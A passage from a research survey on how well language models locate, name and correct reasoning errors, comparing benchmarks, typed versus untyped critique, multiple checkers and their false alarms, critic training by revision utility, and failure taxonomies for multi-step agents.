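Newer tests of error-finding often ask only for the first error. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, does so because it is hard to say whether a step that depends on an earlier mistake is itself wrong. For example, if someone counts peaches as apples and gets 16, dividing 16 by 2 is a valid step but gives a useless result.

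ProcessBench is a widely used test of this kind for math. It has 3,400 solutions with human labels, according to *FaithformBench* (2026), which reuses some of them. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reports results on its school math problems for models that check the whole solution at once:

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | First errors located |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.5% | 45.9% |
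| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.3% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.3% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.3% | 80.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 located the most errors but rejected about a fifth of the correct solutions. These false rejections would be a serious problem for a generator that is usually right. If 95 of 100 solutions were correct, DeepSeek-V3.2 would wrongly reject about 20 and locate about four of the five real errors. The paper's method separates the step where an error becomes visible from the step where it began. It generally locates first errors better than whole-solution checks.

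Models can also judge most steps correctly and still miss the first error. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested models on 100 synthetic solutions of 7 to 10 steps:

| Model | Steps judged correctly | First errors located |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 16.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 63.2% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% |

Some gap is to be expected. If the first error is in step 4, the checker has to accept three sound steps and then reject the fourth. If it judges each step correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, it does this with probability q⁴, or about 56% for GPT-5's 86.6%. Real judgments aren't independent and the first error isn't always in step 4, but the calculation shows how small error rates compound over a solution.

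Gemini 3.1's 82.5% is well above the 60% to 70% that was enough in the simulations by Tyen and colleagues. The tasks are different, so the threshold may not carry over, but we can no longer assume that models can't locate reasoning errors. Each system's checker still needs to be tested, because GPT-5 and Kimi-K2.5 differed by 47 points on the same solutions.

### Noticing an error is easier than naming it

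Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected 232 types of logical fallacy. One is denying the antecedent: if you have a pinna (the visible part of the ear), you can hear; you don't have a pinna; therefore you can't hear. For each type, they had GPT-4 draft ten faulty arguments. Experts corrected the drafts where necessary, then changed each argument as little as possible to make it sound.

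Models first judged whether each argument was sound. In a separate test, they received only the faulty arguments and picked each one's fallacy from the full list.

| Model | Sound or faulty | Name of the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.7% | 35.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 17.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 78.1% | 4.2% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 0.4% |

With 232 options, 35% is far better than chance. GPT-3.5 was worse at judging arguments with formal fallacies, which are errors of logical structure, than those with informal ones (74.1% against 87.9%), but it was better at naming the formal ones (21.6% against 12.9%). Hong and colleagues suggest that models might know the names without really understanding the fallacies.

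A shorter list of error types doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used nine types of math error, such as calculation errors, unit conversion errors and missing steps. GPT-4 inserted one error into each of 1,800 solutions. The next table shows how well three models handled the errors in the 900 solutions based on GSM8K.

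| Model | Noticed an error | Located it | Named its type | Corrected the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.0% | 84.3% | 51.6% | 88.3% |
| GLM-4 | 84.9% | 64.0% | 34.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.7% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 16.9% |

GPT-4 corrected far more answers than it could name errors for, so it didn't need to name an error correctly to correct the answer. It may not have needed to diagnose the error at all. Li and colleagues cite an accuracy of 97% for GPT-4 on GSM8K, so it could have corrected many answers by solving easy problems from scratch.

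The models often mislabeled other types of error as calculation errors, and missing steps were the hardest type to identify. A refiner that acted on such a label would recheck the arithmetic in a solution that was actually missing a step.

People may also find it harder to agree on types than on locations. Three experts checked 50 of Hong and colleagues' arguments and agreed well with the existing labels (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.856). But they only had to decide whether each argument was sound, had the expected fallacy or had a different one, which is easier than choosing from 232 names. Agreement was lower for the runtime errors in code that Nogueira and colleagues classified. Tyen and colleagues found near-perfect agreement on locations, higher than in either of these studies, but they had chosen their tasks to be unambiguous.

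Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, classified by hand the errors in 583 wrong answers from Llama-3.3-70B, because earlier studies had found that even strong models classified errors unreliably. They identified 21 types of error, and some answers had more than one. The most common was applying a theorem where its conditions don't hold. In 37 cases, the model reached the right conclusion but then wrote down the wrong final answer.

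*MAMath-Bench* (2026) has separate prompts for finding wrong, redundant, repeated, missing and swapped steps, so the model doesn't have to choose an error type. MAF similarly divides the work among its checkers.

### Does it help to be told the type?

Li and colleagues also tested prompts that gave the error type but not the location. Average accuracy rose by 47.9% for correcting the answer and 45.9% for finding the faulty step. These gains are large whether they are relative or in percentage points, which their summary doesn't specify.

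However, a prompt that names the error type also tells the model that there is an error. In the ordinary correction task, GPT-3.5 reported an error in only 34.0% of the faulty GSM8K solutions, so it left most of them uncorrected. Being told "this solution contains a unit conversion error" would remove that problem even if the model ignored the words "unit conversion". Li and colleagues compared prompts with and without the type, but they would have needed a third prompt, saying only that the solution was wrong, to isolate the type's effect. According to Yoshida and colleagues, the gains were also limited for open models such as Llama 2, which suggests that a label is not enough for a model that can't work out the cause.

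Hong and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested whether a definition helps models detect fallacies. They put the name and definition of a fallacy before each argument, including the sound arguments that experts had made by correcting faulty ones. The name therefore didn't reveal whether an argument contained an error. Accuracy fell for 14 of the 19 models. Llama2-70B dropped from 80.7% to 55.4%, and GPT-3.5 from 81.0% to 75.4%, while GPT-4 barely changed, from 87.7% to 88.0%.

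Hong and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt may have interfered with the models' judgment. The prompt also told the model that it was trained to identify a particular fallacy, which might have led it to see that fallacy in sound arguments. The same problems could affect multi-aspect feedback (MAF), whose checkers also worked from such definitions, though their error-free examples may have protected them. The experiment tested detection, so it doesn't show whether a correct name helps a refiner.

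A list of error types can also help without a diagnosis of each answer. Yoshida and colleagues turned the most frequent types into five reminders, such as to check that the solution uses all the conditions in the problem and that the conditions of each theorem hold, and added all five to every problem. This produced statistically significant gains in accuracy across three model families. Because no checker had inspected any particular answer, the reminders are better instructions rather than feedback. The same is true of the warning about irrelevant information that Shi and colleagues tried.

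### When the name comes with other information

Few experiments on correction vary the error type while keeping the location and explanation the same.

*REFINER* trained its critic on correct solutions that the researchers had damaged in known ways. For math, the critic's messages name an incorrect number, an incorrect operator or a missing operator. A typical message is that the operator in equation #0 is incorrect, which gives both the type of error and its location. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on SVAMP and GSM8K. "Voting" means sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer.

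| Method | GPT-3.5, SVAMP | GPT-3.5, GSM8K | ChatGPT, SVAMP | ChatGPT, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 67.1 | 63.5 | 68.2 | 74.1 |
| Self-Refine | 67.6 | 63.8 | 68.2 | 74.7 |
| Voting | 69.5 | 65.5 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Trained critic | 70.6 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 75.9 |

The critic beat Self-Refine in every column, but it was at most 1.1 points ahead of voting, which uses no feedback. Neither the error type nor the location was tested alone, so the advantage over Self-Refine could come from the types, the locations or the critic's training. In another comparison, a small model trained with a numerical reward wrote 31.5% of the equations correctly, compared with 47.2% for the same model trained with the structured feedback. But the reward measured word overlap with a reference solution, so it was a poor guide to correctness.

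*REFINER* shows how much a correct diagnosis matters. Replacing the trained critic's feedback with perfect feedback raised the small model's accuracy from 47.2% to 66.0%. When a quarter of the perfect messages were replaced with random ones, the model did worse than with the trained critic, and when more than half were random, the feedback significantly hurt its performance. The small model had learned from perfect feedback and apparently followed whatever feedback it received.

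*Learning to Check* (2024) trained Llama 2 models to check math solutions in a format called Step CoT Check. For each step, the model asks in turn whether the step has a sensible goal, whether the expression fits the problem, and whether the calculation is right. It stops at the first error. In the two simpler formats, the model gives the first wrong step directly or judges each step without an explanation. These are the results for the 13B model:

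| Format | Solutions judged correctly | First errors located | GSM8K accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution, direct | 72.0% | 36% | 48.1% |
| Step by step, direct | 77.5% | 32% | 48.8% |
| Step CoT Check | 81.5% | 48% | 51.2% |

A model trained only to solve problems scored 45.6% on GSM8K. Step CoT Check did best, but it adds both error types and written reasoning about each step, so either could explain the gain. A format with the same amount of reasoning but no error types would separate their effects. Error type also made little difference to how often the model corrected the errors it detected, with rates of 24% for goal errors, 19% for expression errors and 21% for calculation errors.

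For the smaller 7B model, Step CoT Check located only 30% of the first errors, yet correction still raised accuracy on GSM8K from 27.9% to 34.8%. According to the paper, the model often detected a wrong answer without locating the error, which gave it another chance to solve the problem. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the extra attempt.

In *Improving Multi-Hop Reasoning in LLMs by Learning from Rich Human Feedback*, Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024) had annotators correct 2,361 answers by earlier models, choose from four error types and describe each error. One answer said that Robin Williams voiced the Genie in Disney's *Aladdin* and was still alive. The annotator labeled this a factual error, explained that step 2 was wrong because Williams died in 2014, and corrected the answer.

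Joshi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on this feedback and then left out one part at a time. They tested the model on StrategyQA and a sports task that involves judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

| Training data | StrategyQA | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections, error types and descriptions | 61.6% | 75.5% |
| Without error types | 61.6% | 76.5% |
| Without descriptions | 61.1% | 79.5% |

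Leaving out the error types did no harm, and Joshi and colleagues conclude that the corrections were probably more valuable. But the descriptions still identified the faulty step and justified the choice of category, so the model could learn much of the same information without the labels. The experiment also didn't remove both parts at once. Each test set has about 200 questions, so one percentage point is about two questions.

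In another version, the model learned to name the error in an answer and then write the correction. Its accuracy on StrategyQA was 55.5%, compared with 60.4% for an untrained Llama 2 with a few examples in its prompt. On the sports task, it beat the untrained model, 75.8% to 59.7%. The error types may also have improved the model's ability to recognize its mistakes, as Joshi and colleagues argue. The trained model flagged every faulty StrategyQA answer in the test, but it also flagged about 71% of the correct ones, which makes the result less impressive.

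### The test that separates type from location

Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023), in *LLMRefine*, come closest to isolating the effect of the error type. They trained a model on human annotations to mark each error's location, type and severity. For translation, the annotations followed MQM, the error classification system described earlier. Another model, PaLM 2, rewrote the text using either this feedback or less detailed feedback.

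The results below are for outputs in which the checker reported an error. The translation scores come from MetricX, an automatic measure of quality, and the other scores measure word overlap with a reference text. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Feedback | Chinese to English | English to German | Long answers to questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original output) | 66.1 | 77.0 | 17.6 | 25.2 |
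| "Improve this" | 67.7 | 77.1 | 19.2 | 25.5 |
| Quality score | 67.5 | 77.2 | 21.9 | 26.4 |
| Bare verdict | 67.6 | 77.9 | 21.6 | 26.0 |
| Location, type and severity | 68.8 | 78.6 | 26.1 | 28.1 |

Detailed feedback did best on every task. In translation, it beat a bare verdict by only 0.7 to 1.2 points, and much of the gain for Chinese came from asking for an improvement without giving a diagnosis. Professional annotators comparing English-to-German translations preferred the version made with detailed feedback in 34% of cases and the version made with a bare verdict in 18%, and had no preference in the rest.

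Xu and colleagues then varied which details the feedback included, using thousands of outputs from other translation systems. For Chinese-to-English translation, adding the location raised the score by 0.7 points over saying only that the translation contained errors. They report that error type and severity each brought a further gain, and that all three together worked best. This is direct evidence that naming the error type can help beyond giving the location, though they give the size of that gain only in a chart.

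They also report that detailed feedback corrected 17% more errors than coarse feedback for Chinese to English and 13% more for English to German. The same model supplied the feedback and counted the remaining errors, so a rewrite could score well by removing what that model counts as errors. The MetricX scores and the human comparisons avoid this problem, but the human comparisons covered only the full feedback.

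The checker often marked the wrong locations. For Chinese to English, only 30% of the characters it marked were part of an error according to human annotators, and it found 31% of the characters that the annotators had marked. Yet when Xu and colleagues used the annotators' markings as feedback instead of the checker's, the translations scored only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher. PaLM 2 could apparently use rough locations well in translation, where a rewrite can improve a phrase near the marked one. Accurate locations matter more in math, because changing the wrong step can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

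## Do more checkers and more detail keep helping?

More checkers and more detail help only up to a point. Judging each criterion in a separate call helped 2023 models, though most of the gain came from asking more often. Results on later models are mixed as to whether separate calls make verdicts more accurate, and every extra checker adds false alarms. In a large controlled test on translation, long comments led to worse revisions than short ones, and even the revisions based on short comments were no better than the original translations.

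### One call for everything, or one per criterion?

Nathani and colleagues argued that a checker with a long list of error types would handle the later ones badly, but they never tested such a checker. *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison on a related task, choosing the better of two chatbot replies. The model first writes a list of criteria for the question, such as relevance and clarity. A separate call then scores both replies on each criterion, and a final step combines the scores. The program does this with the replies in both orders and declares a tie if the verdicts differ.

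These are the results for LLaMA-2-70B-chat on writing questions:

| Method | Agreement with people | Verdicts that changed with the order of the replies |
|---|---|---|
| One call, no criteria | 0.43 | 51.7% |
| One call, all criteria | 0.43 | 43.0% |
| Several calls, no criteria, majority vote | 0.52 | 35.7% |
| One call per criterion | 0.55 | 17.3% |

The majority vote used as many samples as there were criteria, a control that MAF's ablations lacked. It accounts for 9 of the 12 points gained by using a separate call for each criterion instead of one call for all of them. Separating the criteria can account for the other three points and much of the improvement in consistency. GPT-4 gained only three points from the whole method, from 0.59 to 0.62.

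These results give some support to the complaint about long lists. Adding the criteria to a single call lowered agreement from 0.53 to 0.43 on the opening question of each conversation, but raised it from 0.34 to 0.43 on follow-up questions.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared the two approaches on medical and scientific answers, each with its own list of criteria. They treated the majority verdict of three stronger models as correct. Putting all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller of their two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, raised fewer false alarms but missed more failures. This shift was largest for criteria in the early and middle parts of the list, which doesn't fit the idea that a checker gets worse further down the list. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

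*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a verdict on one criterion often depends on which other criteria are in the prompt. On a set of medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict for 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them together or separately, but all its verdicts matched for only 36% of the conversations. Random variation doesn't explain this, since the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated a judgment.

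Separate calls weren't clearly more accurate, however. The next table shows how often each judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on the medical conversations:

| Judge | One call per criterion | One call for all |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |

The two smaller judges did better with the whole list, but the smaller judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did worse. The two experiments used different models and reference verdicts, and GPT-4.1 can be wrong too, so I wouldn't expect either pattern to hold for every checker.

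Irrelevant criteria are a clearer problem. After the researchers added criteria from unrelated conversations to the prompt, Qwen3-32B kept all its original verdicts for only 20% of answers to scientific questions. A fixed list of error types, most of which don't apply to the task, could have a similar effect.

### Checklists written for one task

The criteria still have to be chosen, and in TICK, a 2024 method by Cook and colleagues, a model chooses them for each task. According to *AutoChecklist* (2026), a single model call turns the instruction into a list of questions. For "Write a haiku about autumn", the list might include "Does the poem have three lines?" and "Is the poem about autumn?" Another call can then answer all the questions together, or the program can make a separate call for each.

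Such a list could also guide revision. *Autorubric* (2026) points out that a system told which criteria it failed can work on those, while an overall score doesn't show it what to fix.

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this with existing checklists. A judge read an answer and its checklist, then chose one to three kinds of improvement from a fixed list of eight. In a second call, without the checklist, the judge turned those choices into concrete advice, and the generator rewrote its answer once. Average scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

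This shows typed advice can work, but the experiment didn't compare it with untyped advice or a plain second attempt. The judge also chose its codes using the checklist that determined the final score. Outside a benchmark, the system would have to write its own checklist, which might leave out what the user cares about.

### What does a "coherence" checker check?

Dividing the work among checkers assumes that each one judges only its own subject. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* by damaging good texts in 18 ways and having models score them on 11 qualities. Human annotators confirmed which qualities each kind of damage should affect.

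One summary says that Josh wants a tablet and that Brian recommends brands other than Apple. In a damaged version, Brian says that Apple is the best brand. This contradicts the source, but the grammar is as good as before. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell for four kinds of damage:

| Damage | Fluency | Coherence | Grammar | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting fact | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 3.68 |
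| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.22 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Negation of a fact | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Putting sentences in the wrong order is a real coherence error, but a conflicting fact lowered the coherence score about 19 times as much. GPT-4 was better at detecting the intended damage but worse at keeping unrelated scores unchanged.

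Telling the models to consider only the named criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. MAF's prompts relied on a similar instruction. More detailed definitions also made little difference, and Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 mostly used the criterion's name.

This matters less for correction than for scoring. If a coherence checker reports a false claim, the refiner can still fix the claim. But the refiner may receive several reports of the same error and none about the disordered sentences. Removing the "coherence" checker in an ablation would then reveal little about the value of checking coherence. These models are old, so the confusion may be milder now, but a checker's name in a prompt is still weak evidence of what it checks.

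### How false alarms add up

Suppose that n checkers inspect a correct answer, and that each has an independent probability a of raising a false alarm. All of them stay silent with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If six checkers err independently and each has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance that at least one flags a correct answer is 26%. With ten checkers at 10%, it is 65%. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, those ten checkers will flag about 52 of the correct ones. Even if they also catch all 20 wrong answers, 72% of the flagged answers need no repair.

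Checkers rarely err independently. The combined false alarm rate would stay at 10% if all ten raised false alarms on the same answers, and would reach 100% if their false alarms never coincided. Checkers that share a model and confuse their criteria probably overlap a good deal, so 65% is likely too high for them.

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold for reporting an error. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 5% with ten independent checkers, each checker's rate has to be about 0.5%. But a stricter threshold also makes each checker miss more real errors.

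Voting is another option. If three independent checkers look for the same error type and two must agree, a 10% false-alarm rate falls to

3a²(1 − a) + a³ = 2.8%

Across ten error types, voting lowers the chance of a false alarm from 65% to about 25%, but requires 30 checks. It also improves detection if each checker catches more than half of the errors, but worsens it if each catches fewer.

Correlated errors make voting much less useful, even when the models come from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared a classifier called Jev with three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The human labels may follow conventions that the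 written criteria don't mention, which would explain some of the overlap.

A final test can undo the damage from a false alarm by keeping the original answer unless the revision does better, for example by passing more unit tests. This works well with a good external tool. A model judge is less reliable, since the one in the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues often failed to prefer the repaired answer.

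### Bugs found and bugs invented

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms in code review. They trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that quotes parts of a program and comments on each. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, so the people rating the critiques knew of at least one problem that a good critique should mention.

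Critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug. Longer critiques were also more likely to contain invented bugs and trivial complaints.

McAleese and colleagues made this trade adjustable. Their program forces the critic to quote another passage and comment on it, keeps the most promising versions, and repeats. This produces 28 candidate critiques. It then chooses the one with the highest value of

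reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages

A higher λ favors longer critiques, which contain more real bugs but also more invented ones. The default setting gave four quoted passages on average.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and often deleted some, caught about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer invented ones. This was a better balance between catching real bugs and inventing false ones than the model achieved by changing λ. Filtering comments before a refiner acts on them may therefore help, although a model doing the filtering might share the critic's mistakes.

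The critic's reports of problems were also informative outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who could read the critique gave the answer a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques rated such answers that low only 6% of the time. Still, about three-quarters of the critic's reports didn't lead to a substantially lower rating.

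(Accounts of CriticGPT's best-known result differ. The paper's abstract says that people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, while OpenAI's summary says that they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's.)

In this study, people rated the critiques, but no model used them to repair the programs. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance would be best for training. For correction, a generator that is usually right needs a more cautious critic, for the same reason as in Tyen and colleagues' break-even calculation.

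### Short comments and long ones

A single checker's comment can also contain too much detail. *Feedback as an Interface*, published in October 2026, varied the amount of detail while trying to keep the judgment the same. Seven models translated sentences from the British and German parliaments in six language directions, then evaluated their own and each other's translations. Another model rewrote 29,400 of the evaluations with instructions to preserve the score, the main issue and the recommendation. The model that had produced each translation then revised it.

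In one example, the German says that heart disease causes more deaths "than all others combined", but the translation says "more than any other single factor". A second phrase is slightly wrong. The short comment gives a score of 75 out of 100, names the two faulty meanings and recommends revising them. The long one also describes what the translation got right, explains each mistake and justifies the score. On average, short comments were about 45% as long as the original evaluations, and long ones were about as long as the originals.

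The main measure was xCOMET, a trained model that predicts translation quality:

| Translations | xCOMET × 100 |
|---|---|
| Original, not revised | 83.46 |
| Revised with the evaluators' own comments | 82.13 |
| Revised with short comments | 83.30 |
| Revised with long comments | 80.67 |

Short comments beat long ones in all 42 comparisons, across every translator and direction. They also did better on a second learned metric, MetricX-24, in a smaller sample. But the average score after short comments was slightly below that of the unrevised translations. The 0.16-point gap is only approximate, because the first two rows cover a larger set of evaluations than the last two.

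Second attempts without feedback scored 0.39 points higher than the originals on a sample of 2,700. So the models could improve their translations a little, but the evaluators' comments usually led to changes that the metric scored lower.

The short comments still named the faulty phrases, so this is evidence against extra explanation more than against specific feedback. It is also unclear whether length itself lowered the scores, because length was almost unrelated to the score within each group of comments. Comments rewritten as a single paragraph, with no instruction to shorten them, scored 83.43. Comments with labeled fields scored 83.69, the highest average of any format.

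Short comments have a less certain advantage over the evaluators' original comments than over long ones. On a subset with three translators and two directions, revisions scored 81.9 with the original comments and 79.4 with the short ones. After a second round, both scored just under 79.

The rewrites weren't perfectly controlled either. Model judges checked 84 rewrites and found that 81 preserved the main issue, but only 70 met a strict standard for preserving the judgment. When the evaluators wrote short or long comments directly, the short ones still did better by 1.15 points.

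The study has no human ratings of the final translations, and xCOMET scored them without reference translations. The seven models had 7 to 27 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger refiner might benefit from the explanations or ignore the bad ones. The study tested only widely used languages. Other tasks might need more explanation than translation does.

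### When the refiner obeys a wrong comment

A wrong comment can be worse than a wrong verdict. In the apple problem, suppose a model correctly answers that Anna and Elsa have 12 apples. If a checker returns only "wrong", the model may recalculate and get 12 again. If a missing-step checker returns "You forgot to add Liz's 4", a model that follows this comment will answer 16.

The translation results suggest that feedback can make output worse even when it hasn't been deliberately corrupted, unlike the random messages in the *REFINER* experiments. The prompt told the translators that they could leave their work unchanged, but Gemma3-27B's average across the seven evaluators still fell from 85.60 to 83.41, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 85.55 to 82.85. Both had started with better translations than most of the other translators.

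Poor first drafts had more room for improvement. Revision with the original comments raised the German-to-Chinese average by 3.29 points, from a starting score of about 71, but lowered the English-to-Spanish average by 5.01 points, from about 88.

We can't tell from these losses how many comments were wrong, because a refiner can also misuse a correct one. To measure how much extra harm a wrong explanation does, a direct test could give the same model correct comments, incorrect comments of equal length and detail, or a bare verdict. The test should include answers that need no correction.

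### Training critics on the revisions they produce

One way to discourage harmful comments is to judge a critic by what happens after someone follows its advice. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, call this Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO). For each answer y₀, the critic writes four critiques, and the generator writes five revisions from each. A judge model compares every revision with the original. The "critique utility" of a critique c is its average score over the M = 5 revisions:

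CU(c) ≈ (1/M) × Σ PS(yⱼ, y₀)

PS is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie, and 0 if it prefers the original. The judge makes each comparison twice, once with the answers in each order. If it prefers the revision in six of the ten comparisons and the original in two, and two are ties, the utility is (6 + 1)/10 = 0.7.

Training then moves the critic towards

log(new probability of c / old probability of c) = CU(c)/β − log Z

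where Z is estimated by averaging exp(CU/β) over the four critiques. Critiques with high utility become more likely and those with low utility less likely. A larger β keeps the critic closer to its original behavior. The method needs no labels for error types, and a false alarm costs the critic utility if it makes a good answer worse.

Yu and colleagues compared this with training on a judge's preferences between the critiques themselves. The table gives the average utility on new prompts, as a percentage, with GPT-4 as the judge:

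| Critic | Before training | Trained on preferred critiques | Trained on utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

For LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, training on critiques that a judge rated highly made revisions worse, while training on utility improved them by 8.5 points. A critique that reads well may not help with revision.

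Utility also has a weakness, because it depends on a model's judgment of whether the revision is better. If that model overvalues style, so will the critic. A critic could also earn high utility by writing a better answer into its comment without diagnosing the error. Tests with known answers partly address the first concern. Yu and colleagues report that the utility-trained critic led to higher accuracy than either of the other critics on all their question-answering, math and programming benchmarks.

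### What do the extra calls cost?

For one round of criticism and one rewrite, the number of model calls is as follows:

| Method | Calls |
|---|---|
| One generic critique | 2 |
| One prompt that lists six error types | 2 |
| Six separate checkers | 7 |
| Six error types, with three votes on each | 19 |
| A search over 28 critiques, as in CriticGPT | 29, plus reward-model scoring |

A critic trained on utility needs only two calls in use, but training it takes 64 calls per training answer (four critiques, 20 revisions and 40 comparisons).

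The number of calls is a poor measure of price, because separate checkers each reread the question and answer but don't necessarily write more in total. Suppose the question and answer take 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), each definition of an error type takes 100, and each comment takes 150. A joint check of six types reads 1,600 tokens and writes 900. Six separate checks read 6,600 and write the same 900. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, the separate checks cost about 1.8 times as much as the joint check, although they use six times as many calls. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise report that judging each criterion separately raises the cost far less than it raises the number of requests.

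The same money could instead pay for more first attempts. When Zhang and colleagues had a judge choose the best of several answers, the average gain over a single answer was 7.8 points with four answers and 17.2 points with 40. The judge used the scoring checklist, as in their revision experiment, so the gains are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use.

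## Do named failure types help agents on long tasks?

An agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Lists of named failure types seem to help agents check their own work, but the measured gains are small. In one test on 50 software bugs, an agent fixed 30 when it reflected in free text, 34 when it used a general list of failure types, and 35 when the list came from its own earlier runs. In a smaller experiment, a prose summary of the same findings worked at least as well as named types.

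### Early errors and long records

On a long task, the mistake that caused a failure may be far from where the failure appears. The same failure can also have different causes, and *ProbeAgent* (2026) points out that these need different fixes. For example, if a file is missing at the end of a run, the agent may have tried to write it and failed, or it may never have tried.

Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, examined 112 failed runs by trip-planning agents. In 27 of them, a rule-based check found a detail in the final plan that contradicted what a tool had returned. Each time, the agent had retrieved the correct detail and introduced the error while writing the plan. To find out when such errors became unavoidable, the researchers kept the first steps of a run and had another model finish it. Of the 20 cases they could label, 14 reached that point in the middle of the run, four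 at the first step and two at the last. These locations are rough because they depend on the second model's ability. A single attempt came within one step of the majority result only 63% of the time.

The record of a run can also be too long to feed back whole. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 50 failed runs with a median record length of 286,000 tokens. On the three benchmarks with the longest records, Claude Opus 4.8's diagnoses got worse as the records grew.

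Many errors don't prevent an agent from completing its task. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) annotated 2,790 runs by research agents and found errors in 36.9% of the successful ones. An agent that stopped to repair every error would often interrupt a run that was going to succeed anyway.

### MAST's fourteen failure modes

The best-known failure taxonomy for agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks into 14 failure modes:

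| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
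| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Unlike the error types for single answers, such as arithmetic errors, most of these types describe how the agents worked. An agent can repeat steps or skip a check in any subject.

A fixed list of failure types still depends on the systems it was drawn from. MAST's agents shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep a private context, and found that three of MAST's failure modes (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) do not arise there. It also found failures that MAST does not list, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a capability it needs.

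### Which step caused the failure?

Researchers define the cause of a failure in different ways. *Aegis* (2025) defines it as the first subtask that fails, excluding errors that the agent corrects without affecting the outcome. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* uses the moment when a run becomes unrecoverable. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the failure that best explains the bad outcome. These could be three different steps of the same run. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that model judges also disagree about detailed causes when they have identical inputs.

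In the original tests on Who&When, a set of failed multi-agent runs, the best automated method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the exact step only 14.2% of the time, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Scores in recent studies are still low. The last column of the table shows how much each study's own method improved on a single pass by the same model.

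| Test | What the model has to find | Model | Single pass | With added method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | Type of root cause (F1, from 0 to 1) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| TRAIL | Location and type together | GPT-5.5 | 14.3% | 20.7% |
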